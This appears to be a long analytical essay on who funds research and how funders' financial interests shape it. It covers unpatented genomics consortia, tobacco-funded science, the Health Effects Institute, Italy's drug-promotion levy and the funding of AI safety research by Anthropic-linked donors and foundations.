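Lutnick wanted to divide the universities' patent income differently, but some funders prevent that income by paying for research only on the condition that nobody patents the results. If the Orchard Fund made its grants on this condition, neither the coating nor the pruning calendar would earn royalties for the Fund, the university or the chemist. The Bayh-Dole Act removes only the funding agency's financial interest. Even under a no-patent condition, a manufacturer would prefer the coating because it could sell the product, and this matters if manufacturers help to pay for the research.

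### How to keep a result unpatented

The simplest method is to publish quickly. Only new inventions can be patented, so a published result becomes "prior art", which patent offices should count against later applications. In February 1996, scientists and funders from several countries met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome. According to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, they agreed to put raw data online immediately, give nobody early access and seek no patents. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of these rules, reports that Francis Collins, a leader of the project, told Congress in 1998 that Celera's plan to release data quarterly was weaker than release within 24 hours, which discouraged patenting.

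Publishing a result does not guarantee that it is free of patent claims, as *Genomics in the public domain* points out. The American grace period lets researchers apply for a patent up to a year after they publish, so a funder also needs its researchers to promise not to. Publication cannot defeat an application that somebody else has already filed, and readers may patent their own improvements.

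A grant agreement can forbid researchers to patent their results, but it binds only the people who sign it. The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), which studies human proteins, tries to extend the ban to laboratories that use its materials. Its *SGC Open Science Trust Agreement* makes recipients trustees of the materials, with the aim of keeping both the materials and the results obtained with them free of patents.

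Under an open licence, the owner keeps the legal right but lets anyone use the result on conditions that keep it open. Merges (2004), in *A New Dynamism in the Public Domain*, explains that programmers need such conditions because copyright would otherwise let a company add its own code to a free program and restrict the combined version.

These conditions can also limit data sharing. The International HapMap Project, which studied patterns in how genetic variants are inherited together, at first made users accept a licence online before they could see its data. The Sanger Institute's *International HapMap Consortium Releases All Data to the Public* (2004) reports that this kept the data out of major public databases, which accept only data without conditions. The project dropped the licence after concluding that anyone could derive those patterns from the raw data clearly enough for the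 patterns to count as prior art.

In defensive filing, an organisation applies for a patent to stop others from getting one. IBM started a bulletin in 1958 in which it published inventions it did not want to patent, but a publication counted as prior art only from the day it appeared. In 1984 Congress created the statutory invention registration (SIR), which gave its owner no power to exclude anyone but counted as prior art from the day of filing. Other countries' patent systems counted it only from publication, and Merges gives this as one reason it was unpopular. Congress voted in 2011 to abolish it. An applicant can still get the same effect by letting the patent office publish an ordinary application and then abandoning it.

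### The SNP Consortium

A single nucleotide polymorphism (SNP) is a place in the genome where one chemical unit of DNA commonly differs between people. Maps of SNPs help researchers find genes that affect disease or drug response. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) reports that Abbott Laboratories announced in 1997 that it would invest up to $45 million in the French company Genset to build private SNP databases and patent potentially valuable SNPs. One gene can contain many SNPs, so a company developing a drug might have needed licences from several owners.

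Each drug company could have protected itself by patenting SNPs too, but that would have made the problem worse for the others. In April 1999, ten of them joined the Wellcome Trust in paying for a public map. Russo's *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* described their choice as one between spending a few million dollars each on shared research and spending tens of millions working alone. The SNP Consortium's *Program Summary* (1999) gives a budget of $44 million, $3 million from each company and $14 million from Wellcome. The consortium, a non-profit, paid academic centres to find 300,000 SNPs in two years and map half of them.

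Suppose one of the centres found a SNP in August 1999 but the consortium could not map it until March 2000. The consortium would file a provisional application in August, which fixes a date but lapses after a year. It would then keep the SNP secret until March, because releasing it unmapped might help someone else patent it. It planned to convert every provisional application into a full one, and then into an SIR when the SNP was ready for release. A rival who found the same SNP in December would be too late to patent it. Members received the data at the same time as everyone else, despite paying $3 million.

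Wang's *Identification and mapping of single nucleotide polymorphisms in the human genome* (2002), one of the resulting applications, looks much like an ordinary attempt to get a patent. The first provisional application dates from August 9, 1999, and a full one followed on August 8, 2000, just within the year. The 2002 publication claims probes for 84,616 DNA sequences and names the consortium as the owner. The application was defensive because the consortium promised to allow no patents to issue, as reported in the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Human Genome Project and SNP Consortium Announce Collaboration to Identify New Genetic* (2000). Outsiders have to trust a defensive filer to keep such a promise until it formally gives up its rights.

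The consortium had mapped 102,719 SNPs by July 2000 and eventually released 1.8 million. *Openness as infrastructure* puts total contributions at more than $50 million, or roughly $28 per SNP, compared with $147 in the original plan. Much of this improvement depended on public money, because the consortium found and mapped SNPs faster by using the Human Genome Project's sequence.

Nobody seems to have compared research on these SNPs with research on company-controlled SNPs, so the slower progress on Celera's genes is still the closest evidence of how much free access helps research. The map seems to have affected competitors, though. Sturdy reports that by 2005 even the most confident of them had conceded that they might as well release their own SNPs.

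Sturdy argues that the drug companies were protecting their dominant position from newer biotechnology companies, and that calling the result a "commons" obscures this. Merges views such spending more favourably, as a "property-preempting investment" and a way for the patent system to correct some of its own excesses. They largely agree about the motive. The companies gave up the chance to own SNPs, which they needed for their research, and kept the chance to patent the drugs they hoped to develop from it.

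This left them with a financial interest in what the consortium studied, but little opportunity to act on it. The plan called for SNPs spread evenly across the genome, so no member could direct the money towards the genes that interested it most.

### Paying to nominate a protein

A company that had paid nothing got the same SNP data as one that had paid $3 million. A company that expected the others to go ahead anyway could save its money by staying out. The SGC also gives away its results, so it has the same problem, but it offers its members a say in what it studies.

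The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), which began work in 2003, commits its scientists to releasing their results as quickly as possible and not seeking patents on them, even when they collaborate with companies. The SGC works out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, which helps chemists design drugs to fit them, and makes chemical probes, which researchers use to find out what a protein does.

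According to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *FAQ for Non-Scientists*, a donation of €5 million gives an organisation the right to nominate proteins for study. Nine drug companies were members in the phase from 2020 to 2025. UIDP's *Open Science in Cross-Sector Partnerships* adds that members can work on joint probe projects, nominate people to committees and the board, and send scientists to work in the consortium's laboratories.

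Asking for a particular protein can reveal what drug a company is working on. Perkmann and Schildt (2015), in *Open data partnerships between firms and universities*, found that the SGC let companies disclose their research problems with less risk of helping competitors. It also made questions shaped by industry more attractive to academic scientists, who could also pursue their own goals. This is a milder form of the selection effects described earlier. The scientists get publications and research they value while producing answers the companies can use.

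Suppose three manufacturers each paid $1 million to a similar consortium on apple scab. They would probably nominate fungal proteins that a coating could attack. None of them would have a reason to nominate the pruning calendar for study, even if the consortium owned no patents and its scientists published every result promptly and honestly.

Public and charitable members can counteract this if they have enough votes and money. Wellcome helps to fund the SGC. *Accelerating target discovery using pre-competitive open science* (Low, Bountra and Lee, 2016) describes a partnership with Myeloma UK, a blood cancer charity. The charity chose to support open research on its patients' disease, whereas the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation had negotiated a royalty. Companies may also nominate proteins that academics have neglected. *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way to Accelerate Drug*,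 an article in favour of the SGC, says that much of the SGC's work is on less-studied areas of biology. It is hard to tell how much the companies' nominations changed without a list of the proteins the SGC would have chosen if it had no company members.

Researchers have used the SGC's results. *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships* reports that by 2013 the SGC had produced 1,195 protein structures, 98 antibodies, and 17 chemical probes and compound tools. The article in favour of the SGC reports that it had distributed tens of thousands of DNA clones and thousands of samples of chemical inhibitors, and that hundreds of academic papers had used its materials. But these counts have no comparison group. A patent owner that gave academics free licences and sent them the same materials might have attracted just as many users.

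### An institute that never patents

The Mario Negri Institute, an Italian medical research centre founded in 1961, has about 900 staff and does not patent its discoveries. The first reason it gives in *Why do we not patent our findings?* is freedom to choose research topics, because trying to earn money from patents would "inevitably" move its work towards the most financially rewarding research. It also wants its scientists to be able to publish without delay, criticise drug companies and advise regulators without a stake in any product.

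The Mario Negri Institute does not object to other people's patents. In the 1960s and 1970s, when Italy had no drug patents, it argued for introducing them to encourage innovation. It also accepts money from companies, although its *How we support ourselves* rules out funds meant to promote commercial products. So it still has some financial reason to please sponsors, even though it has given up royalties. Its rule of testing new drugs against the best available treatment may help counter this. Companies often avoid that comparison in the trials they pay for.

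The institute's survival for more than 60 years shows that a large research centre can operate without royalties, which bring in little money for most American universities anyway. It is hard to know whether the policy changed what the institute studied, because there is no similar institute that did patent its research to compare it with.

### Will a company develop a result that nobody owns?

The main objection to no-patent funding is that companies will not pay to turn an unprotected result into a product. Drug companies' response to the NIH's non-exclusive licences in the 1960s gives this objection some support. According to Sturdy, the NIH's patent counsel later called that response "a virtual boycott". But the companies were also campaigning for exclusive rights at the time, so refusing to use the inventions may have been partly a bargaining tactic. Thirty years later, many of the same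 companies were paying for unpatented SNPs, probably because they could patent later inventions that built on them.

The same distinction applies to apple scab. Suppose the Orchard Fund pays for research that identifies a protein the fungus needs to survive, and the Fund publishes the finding without patenting it. Each manufacturer can design its own chemical to attack the protein, patent the chemical and spend $30 million on field trials. If the Fund instead publishes the recipe for a finished coating, no manufacturer can get the exclusivity that would make the trials worth paying for.

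Most of the successful cases resemble the protein. Alan Williamson, who designed a public database of gene sequences for the drug company Merck, argued in the 1990s that free sequences would stimulate patentable inventions once scientists learned what the genes did. Merck began the project with $10 million in 1994, and by 1998 the project had published more than 800,000 sequences. Nobody patented the original Cambridge method for making monoclonal antibodies, but companies later patented antibodies and made billions from them. In the Celera study, genes that had always been public were more likely to be used in a diagnostic test than genes that had not.

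A ban can also prevent more patents than the funder intends. Publishing a chemical probe may make similar molecules too obvious to patent, even if one of them would have been a better drug. *NIH data and resource sharing data release and intellectual property policies* warns that restricting companies' patents on later uses of shared data could hold back product development. A funder that wants companies to take over development should therefore apply the ban only to the results it funds, not to later inventions.

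Companies sometimes invest in products they cannot own exclusively. Merges reports that IBM spent $1 billion on Linux in 2001. IBM expected to earn money from hardware, consulting and other software, and a free operating system made it less dependent on Microsoft. A company that sold spraying equipment might similarly pay for trials of an unpatented coating in order to sell more equipment. Drug companies can also get some protection without a patent. In the United States, a new active ingredient generally receives five years of protection from generic competition after approval, though that may be too short to recover the cost of a large trial.

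The objection is strongest when the unpatented result is itself the product, it still needs expensive tests, and nobody has anything else to sell alongside it. If the Orchard Fund bans patents on a finished coating, it should expect to pay the $30 million for field trials itself or persuade a government to pay.

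## Independent selection when interested companies pay

The drug companies that funded the Structural Genomics Consortium could not patent its results, but funding it still gave them a say in which proteins it studied. A funder can instead take companies' money and let people who do not work for them choose the research, as the Alignment Project also does in AI safety. The tobacco industry promised this kind of independence and broke the promise. American vehicle makers and Italian drug companies have paid for research on terms that give them less control.

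### Where a company can stop a study

Suppose ten makers of orchard sprays each pay $300,000 a year to an institute that funds research on their products, and a biologist wants to test whether the sprays harm bees. The manufacturers could appoint directors who don't think the institute should be concerned with bees, or write a call for proposals that covers only fungi. If the study went ahead anyway, they could ask to see the results first and press for changes, use a clause in the contract to stop the biologist from publishing, or, if those efforts failed, stop paying the institute.

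An independent panel that chose between applications would not, by itself, take away any of these powers. The power to stop paying is particularly hard to remove from a voluntary arrangement. The manufacturers may never need to use it, because the institute's staff may decide not to fund a bee study if they expect to lose $3 million a year by doing so. They can more easily take the risk if they expect only one manufacturer to leave.

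### The Council for Tobacco Research

In December 1953 the heads of the six largest American cigarette makers met in New York to discuss the bad publicity about smoking and cancer, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The next year they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John W. Hill, the head of a public relations company, had convinced them to support science rather than shun it. By funding research, they could draw attention to scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease.

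SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* quotes the council's promise that a scientific advisory board would select independent scientists, who would have "complete scientific freedom" in their research. SourceWatch, a campaigning website, objects that the council had no need to interfere if it chose friendly scientists who relied on its grants. The objection is plausible and resembles the "industrial selection" that critics of technology companies describe, but it does not show how many of the scientists were friendly.

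The evidence is better for the grants that bypassed the board. The Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994) described internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. During the 1970s and 1980s, top lawyers from the major companies made these "special project" grants to scores of scientists and research organisations, favouring scientists whose work might help defend the industry in court.

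The US government later sued the companies for fraud. In its proposed findings, the Department of Justice (2003) argued that lawyers had recommended which special projects to approve and that the companies had accepted their recommendations. The judge largely agreed. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, ruled that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers, and counted the special projects among the research that their executives and lawyers directed. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes her conclusion that the lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake". An appeals court upheld the ruling in part in 2009. Besides the special projects, the lawyers had several "special accounts" that also let them bypass the board.

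These lawyers could use even an accurate, well-designed study that did not deny that smoking causes cancer. If it showed that heredity also affects the risk, they could argue that something other than cigarettes had made a particular smoker ill. Research on the harm from smoking itself was like Project C, the safety study in the earlier formula.

It is less clear how far the companies influenced the advisory board's own grants. A trial document on the Department of Justice's website has separate chapters on whether public relations affected these grants and whether the council censored research. Even if the board chose every grant honestly, it gave the council a respectable programme to publicise, which helped the companies. An independent board can therefore make an organisation look more trustworthy than it is.

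Some researchers have concluded that nobody should accept tobacco money, however carefully an independent panel hands it out. *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* (Hedley, 2004) presents the position of a society of tobacco researchers, after two posters at its annual meeting acknowledged funding from a Philip Morris programme. A ban makes sense if the company benefits mainly from being associated with science, since no method of selection can prevent that. But the same ban on every industry whose products cause harm would have stopped vehicle makers from helping to pay for research on exhaust fumes.

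### The Health Effects Institute

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions. The EPA regulates these emissions and manufacturers have to comply, so each had reason to distrust research the other paid for alone.

The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) explains how the institute limits its sponsors' influence. The sponsors approve the institute's board members, who cannot be affiliated with a sponsor. The board appoints a research committee and a separate review committee, whose members must also be unaffiliated. Sponsors can suggest topics and comment on draft calls for proposals, but the research committee sets the final priorities. Outside experts score the applications, the research committee chooses among the best, and the board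 approves the choice.

When a study is finished, the review committee sends the report to outside reviewers, asks for revisions and writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes with the report. HEI makes all results public, along with as much of the underlying data as confidentiality allows. For studies that involve human subjects or are likely to influence regulation, it also brings in outside auditors partway through.

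Two committees cost more than one, but the committee that chose a study has a reason to want it to look like a good choice, while a separate review committee has less reason to overlook its faults. Publishing everything also stops a manufacturer from suggesting a topic and then withholding an unwelcome result, which a firewall around the choice of grants would not do.

The sponsors' approval of the board is a weaker point, because a manufacturer could object to a director who seemed too keen on regulation. But the EPA could object to one who seemed too close to the industry, so the process probably favours people whom both sides can tolerate. If only manufacturers had to approve the board, the process would favour people they liked.

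### The Six Cities reanalysis

The Harvard Six Cities Study and a larger study by the American Cancer Society linked fine particles in the air to higher death rates. In 1997 the government based new air pollution standards on these studies. Industry groups and lawmakers questioned the studies' reliability, but the researchers could not simply publish the data because they had promised to protect participants' privacy.

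HEI organised an independent reanalysis that kept the participants' information private. Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) says the resulting report, published in 2000, confirmed the original findings. The result was unwelcome to the industry groups that had questioned the studies, even though HEI depended on industry for much of its money. An institute that existed to protect vehicle makers could have used the reanalysis to cast doubt on the evidence for expensive standards.

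However, the result suited the EPA, HEI's other main sponsor, so the reanalysis shows only that HEI could disappoint one of its sponsors. A finding that an EPA rule had achieved nothing would test HEI's independence from the agency. HEI does fund studies of whether particular policies worked. One in its 2025 report found that local, short-term measures against traffic congestion had little effect on harmful birth outcomes, while long-term national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced them. The second finding is again more welcome to a regulator than to a manufacturer.

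HEI's separation is also less complete than its strategic plan suggests. According to the plan, sponsors play no role in reviewing the research, but in its annual report HEI thanks 21 peer reviewers for the energy programme, including one each from ExxonMobil, the American Petroleum Institute and the EPA, which all fund HEI. These three may have reviewed a summary of existing research rather than a study that HEI had funded, and people in the oil industry have relevant expertise on oil wells. The other 18 reviewers could also have outvoted them. Still, readers could better judge their influence if HEI listed the reports each of them reviewed.

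### HEI's money in 2025 and 2026

The EPA has cut its support for HEI's main programme from $5 million a year to $3 million, before allowing for inflation. Environmental Protection's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011) reported an award of $25 million over five years, and EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* lists another $25 million for the five years to March 2025. The next award runs from September 2025 to August 2030 and is worth $15 million, according to a copy of the federal record on HigherGov.

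The Health Effects Institute (HEI) says in *HEI Sponsors* that it typically receives balanced funding from the EPA and the vehicle industry. In the year to June 2025, however, EPA grants for HEI's air pollution programme fell to $2.2 million, from $4.3 million the year before. Industry contributions hardly changed, at just under $5.3 million, so industry's share of the combined total rose from 55 to 70 per cent. If industry contributions stay the same and the EPA pays $3 million a year, that share will be about 64 per cent.

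These percentages may overstate the vehicle makers' influence, because some of the industry money may have come from oil companies. The EPA more than doubled its payments for HEI's separate energy programme, to $5.1 million, so its total payments to HEI rose. But HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years.

HEI's 2025 report names 19 sponsors from the vehicle industry, so a manufacturer that disliked a result could leave without closing the programme. But HEI has no substitute for the EPA. *EPA Research Cuts Stoke Fears Over Scientific Independence* (Reilly, 2025) reported that the agency was dissolving its research office, which HEI had listed among its sponsors, and had ended some projects because they no longer matched the administration's priorities. The new $15 million came from the agency's air and radiation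 office instead.

Nothing suggests that the EPA reduced the grant to punish HEI for a result. Still, the arrangement relies on government funding to balance the manufacturers' funding, and in 2025 the manufacturers were the steadier source for the air pollution programme. HEI planned to start new studies in 2026, including work on satellite measurements of air quality.

### Italy's levy on drug promotion

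A 2003 Italian law requires drug companies to give the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA) a percentage of what they spend on promoting medicines to doctors, pharmacists and other health professionals. DLA Piper, a law firm, reports that a 2021 law raised the rate from 5 to 7 per cent to provide more money for research on rare diseases.

The levy excludes some of what companies spend on promotion. AIFA's *Self-certification and 7% contribution* (2025) told companies to declare their 2024 spending themselves and to leave out staff costs. A company that spent €10 million on advertising and events and another €10 million on sales staff would owe €700,000 rather than €1.4 million. AIFA was still collecting the levy in March 2026, when it sent companies their payment instructions (AIFA, 2026).

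Part of the money pays for non-commercial research by Italian scientists. AIFA's *Independent clinical research* lists comparisons between medicines, safety studies, research on rare diseases and work on how to use existing treatments better. Drug companies often avoid direct comparisons with a rival's product. Under the levy, a company whose drug does worse in such a comparison cannot cut off the researchers' funding in response. It can reduce its payments only by spending less on promotion.

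This gives the programme a small financial interest of its own. If a company stopped spending €10 million a year on promoting a drug because of a trial's results, the levy would lose €700,000 a year, unless the company promoted something else instead. The Italian state also pays for many of the country's medicines, so it would benefit financially if a cheap drug worked as well as an expensive one. That might lead AIFA to favour some comparisons over others, though patients and taxpayers could benefit from the results.

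The levy's rate is much easier to establish than its results. Independent research receives only a share of the fund, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean more trials. Parliament can also change how the money is used, as it did when it raised the rate to support work on rare diseases. Companies cannot withdraw their own contributions, but they can lobby politicians to lower the levy or to spend the money on questions less inconvenient for them.

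### Which features matter

The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Council for Tobacco Research | Health Effects Institute | Italian levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Who controls the topics | The advisory board for ordinary grants, lawyers for special projects | The research committee, after suggestions from sponsors | AIFA, within limits set by law |
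| Publication | The council promised scientific freedom, but critics accused it of censorship | HEI publishes all results with a commentary | Paying the levy does not entitle a company to block publication |
| Who can withdraw the money | The cigarette makers | Any sponsor, most easily when funding is up for renewal | Parliament |

The tobacco case is the strongest argument for requiring all the money to go through the independent selectors. An advisory board offers little protection if sponsors can pay for other projects under the same organisation's name. An organisation can run separate programmes if each has its own independent committee, as HEI does with its three programmes, which have different sponsors. An outsider assessing such a body should ask how much of its research budget the committee controls, as well as who sits on it.

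HEI's record offers some support for combining sponsors with opposing interests and for publishing every result, but it is hard to say which matters more because HEI has done both. Even with opposing interests, a regulator and a manufacturer have little reason to suggest a study that would embarrass them both, so the research committee would have to think of it without their help.

Compulsory payment is the only one of these features that stops a company from punishing an unwelcome result by withdrawing its money. Italy has kept such a levy going for more than 20 years, but this does not show that the resulting trials were better than the ones companies would have funded, or that AIFA chose them well. A voluntary body could get some of the same protection by asking for several years' money in advance, although its sponsors could still refuse to renew.

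Three cases are too few to separate the effects of these features from the effects of other differences. The cigarette makers wanted to create doubt, and might have corrupted even a body with HEI's rules. Companies that sincerely want credible answers may be more willing to accept strict rules, in which case the rules would be partly a sign of good intentions rather than the cause of good research.

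The evidence is also uneven across the cases. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco industry's private documents, while most of the evidence about HEI comes from its own publications, and most of that about the levy comes from the agency that collects it. HEI could make the comparison fairer by publishing its sponsors' comments on each draft call for proposals alongside the final version.

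## Who pays for AI safety research and who owns the results

The Health Effects Institute keeps vehicle makers' staff off the committees that choose its research. AI safety research has fewer such barriers. Frontier developers employ many of the researchers who study their models, and several of the largest outside funders own shares in one of these companies.

Many of the sums involved now depend on the share price of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) calculates that this price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it has promised but not yet issued. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares ended their first day of trading at just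 over $97.

### Research inside the companies

A frontier developer fills all four roles in its own safety research, from paying for it to profiting from the results.

Customers and investors pay for the research. Anthropic listed safety research among the uses for its May 2026 funding round, alongside more computing power and new products. Its initial public offering raised about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised that day to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and not to "bend to either business or political pressure".

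Anthropic is under considerable financial pressure. The Tech Portal reports that it has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion. It has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive a safety finding that delayed a product for several months, but the delay would be expensive.

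Anthropic has partly separated control of the company from a financial interest in it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, so it may pursue its stated mission as well as shareholders' profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and its five trustees have no financial interest in the company, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

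However, the seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Anthropic set out these arrangements in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares. After reading the filing closely, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The people who run the research also own a lot of stock. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, has 242.4 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Like the other founders, he has pledged to give away 80 per cent.

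### The OpenAI Foundation

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, owns part of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. After a restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion, while current and former employees and outside investors held 47 per cent, according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft held the remaining 27 per cent. The Foundation also appoints and removes the company's directors, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site.

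OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents the link between the company's success and the Foundation's budget as an advantage, because a more valuable stake in the company will pay for more philanthropy. The Foundation's first commitment is $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", which means building protection against AI's risks much as the cybersecurity industry did for the internet. Longterm Wiki reports that the Foundation plans to give at least $1 billion in grants in 2026 and 2027, which will also cover economic impact and civil society.

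Like Wellcome before 1986, the OpenAI Foundation depends on one company. But unlike Wellcome, it also has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt the release of a model. If halting a release reduced OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion at the 2025 valuation, more than the minimum it planned to give away in two years. Releasing a dangerous model could cost the Foundation more, so its financial interest does not always favour release. It favours release most clearly when the harm would fall on people other than OpenAI's customers and investors, or would come much later.

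### Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values the Anthropic founders' pledge at $112 billion. The seven founders together hold about 1.68 billion shares, which were worth $140 billion at $83 each, and the pledge is 80 per cent of that. By the end of the first day's trading, the pledge was worth about $131 billion. The founders can still change their minds, and they cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year.

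Anthropic employees can pledge shares to charities of their choice, and the company adds more. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, says the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. For example, if an engineer with a three-to-one match gives 1,000 shares to a research institute when the price is $95, the institute receives 4,000 shares worth $380,000. If the price drops to $50 before the institute sells, those shares are worth $200,000.

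TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could reach $53 billion. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported that the company had recorded its giving as a non-cash expense. Shareholders bear this cost because each new share reduces the fraction of the company they own. According to thezvi, employees also receive special shares with votes on a few matters, almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity.

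Anthropic has also committed 5 per cent of its stock, in non-voting shares, to a Public Benefit Fund inside the company. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. The company had already committed $200 million to studying AI's economic effects.

The fund has an unusually strong financial interest because it can receive another 2 per cent of the company if the valuation rises more than 50 per cent above its level at the share sale. At $83 a share, the fund's nearly 850 million shares were worth about $71 billion. If the price rose 50 per cent, passing $124.50, and the fund received the extra shares, its holding would be worth about $148 billion, more than twice as much.

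It is too early to say how much of this money will pay for safety research. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that staff donations would probably go to such research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes charities for wild animals and other neglected causes that are also preparing for donations. But even 1 per cent of the founders' pledge would be more than $1 billion, a very large sum in a field where many grants are below $1 million.

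A research group that hopes for this money has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's employees. The company has about 5,300, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that about half of them use the matching programme. This gives critics some protection, because no single manager can cut off their funding. Some employees may even prefer to fund critics. But employees share an employer, many of the same friends and an interest in the same share price. A group that wanted Anthropic to stop building models would probably find fewer donors among them than a group that wanted to improve the company's tests.

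### Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, recommends grants. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The two organisations are legally separate.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) shows how such a funder can shape a research agenda. The call offered about $40 million over five months and listed 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy particularly wanted proposals in eight of them and set a high bar for three: models designed to be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to controlling systems far more capable than people. It warned that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with".

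One of the funding call's eight favoured areas was finding ways to make models do what their developers had clearly tried to prevent. Such findings could embarrass any developer, so a funder trying to protect one would probably have chosen different areas. The call also offered to pay for access to frontier models, so some of the grant money may have gone to developers in fees.

The field depends heavily on this one source of funding. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter itbb, estimates that the source provides 30 to 40 per cent of tracked AI safety funding. This estimate is uncertain because the article gives $336 million as the total both for AI safety since 2017 and for all causes since 2011. The article also uses tax filings from Redwood Research, a laboratory that tests safety methods, which reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. The filings include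 no explanation for the fall, which might only reflect the timing of grants. A group with such irregular income still has good reason to avoid offending a large donor, whether or not the donor owns shares.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. itbb found no evidence that he has influenced Coefficient Giving's grants since then.

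Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in Anthropic and donates to organisations that study it. He led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given about $150 million since 2019. How much he stands to gain from Anthropic depends on how many of his shares he has kept.

Other donors use pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, whose managers combine many people's gifts and choose the recipients. An Anthropic employee who gives to a pooled fund has less control over which group benefits. The recipient may not know whose money it received, which makes it harder to please the donor but also harder to disclose the donor's financial interest.

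IAPS, an AI policy institute, accepts no money from for-profit organisations, so it could not take a grant from Anthropic itself. It could still take one from a charity that owned Anthropic shares, unless it decided that the gift might compromise its independence.

### What a 0.8 per cent holding is worth

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes's report that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away Anthropic shares by moving them into an unnamed nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. It also cites Forbes's later estimate that the holding was up to 0.8 per cent of the company.

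At the $965 billion valuation of May 2026, a 0.8 per cent stake in Anthropic was worth about $7.7 billion. If a safety researcher then published a finding that cut the company's value by 0.1 per cent, shareholders would lose $965 million in total, and this holder would lose about $7.7 million. If the researcher's grant had been $500,000, the holder's loss would be about 15 times the grant.

This calculation shows an incentive, but it is not evidence that Moskovitz, Tuna or anyone at Coefficient Giving has refused a study or softened a finding because of the shares.

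The real holding may also be much smaller. Forbes valued it at $500 million in November 2025. For the same shares to be worth $7.7 billion by May 2026, Anthropic's value would have had to rise fifteenfold in six months, so either the Forbes estimate was far too low or the true figure is well below that upper limit. If the holding were worth $500 million, the same finding would cost $500,000.

Moskovitz has replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving. The latest available tax filing for Good Ventures reports $10.1 billion in assets but groups private companies into general categories, so it does not show whether Good Ventures holds the shares.

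The reply answers a charge of personal enrichment, but a financial incentive remains because a foundation with $7.7 million less can make fewer grants. If each dollar of future grants produced 90 cents of social value, a well-meaning foundation using the earlier formula would count the loss as $6.9 million. A finding that prevented a serious accident could easily be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the public, so the foundation should still pay for the research. The incentive matters more when a project would produce only modest benefits, or when nobody knows what it will find.

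Ordinary movements in the share price cause far larger losses. On the first day of trading, the price fell from $111.50 at the opening to about $97 at the close. Somebody with 0.8 per cent of the shares outstanding would have lost about $1.5 billion, or 200 times the $7.7 million loss from the finding. Such a shareholder therefore seems unlikely to weigh the smaller loss deliberately, but could still be influenced by a general wish for the company to do well. That wish could also encourage some safety research, such as a study likely to make a rival's models look worse than Anthropic's.

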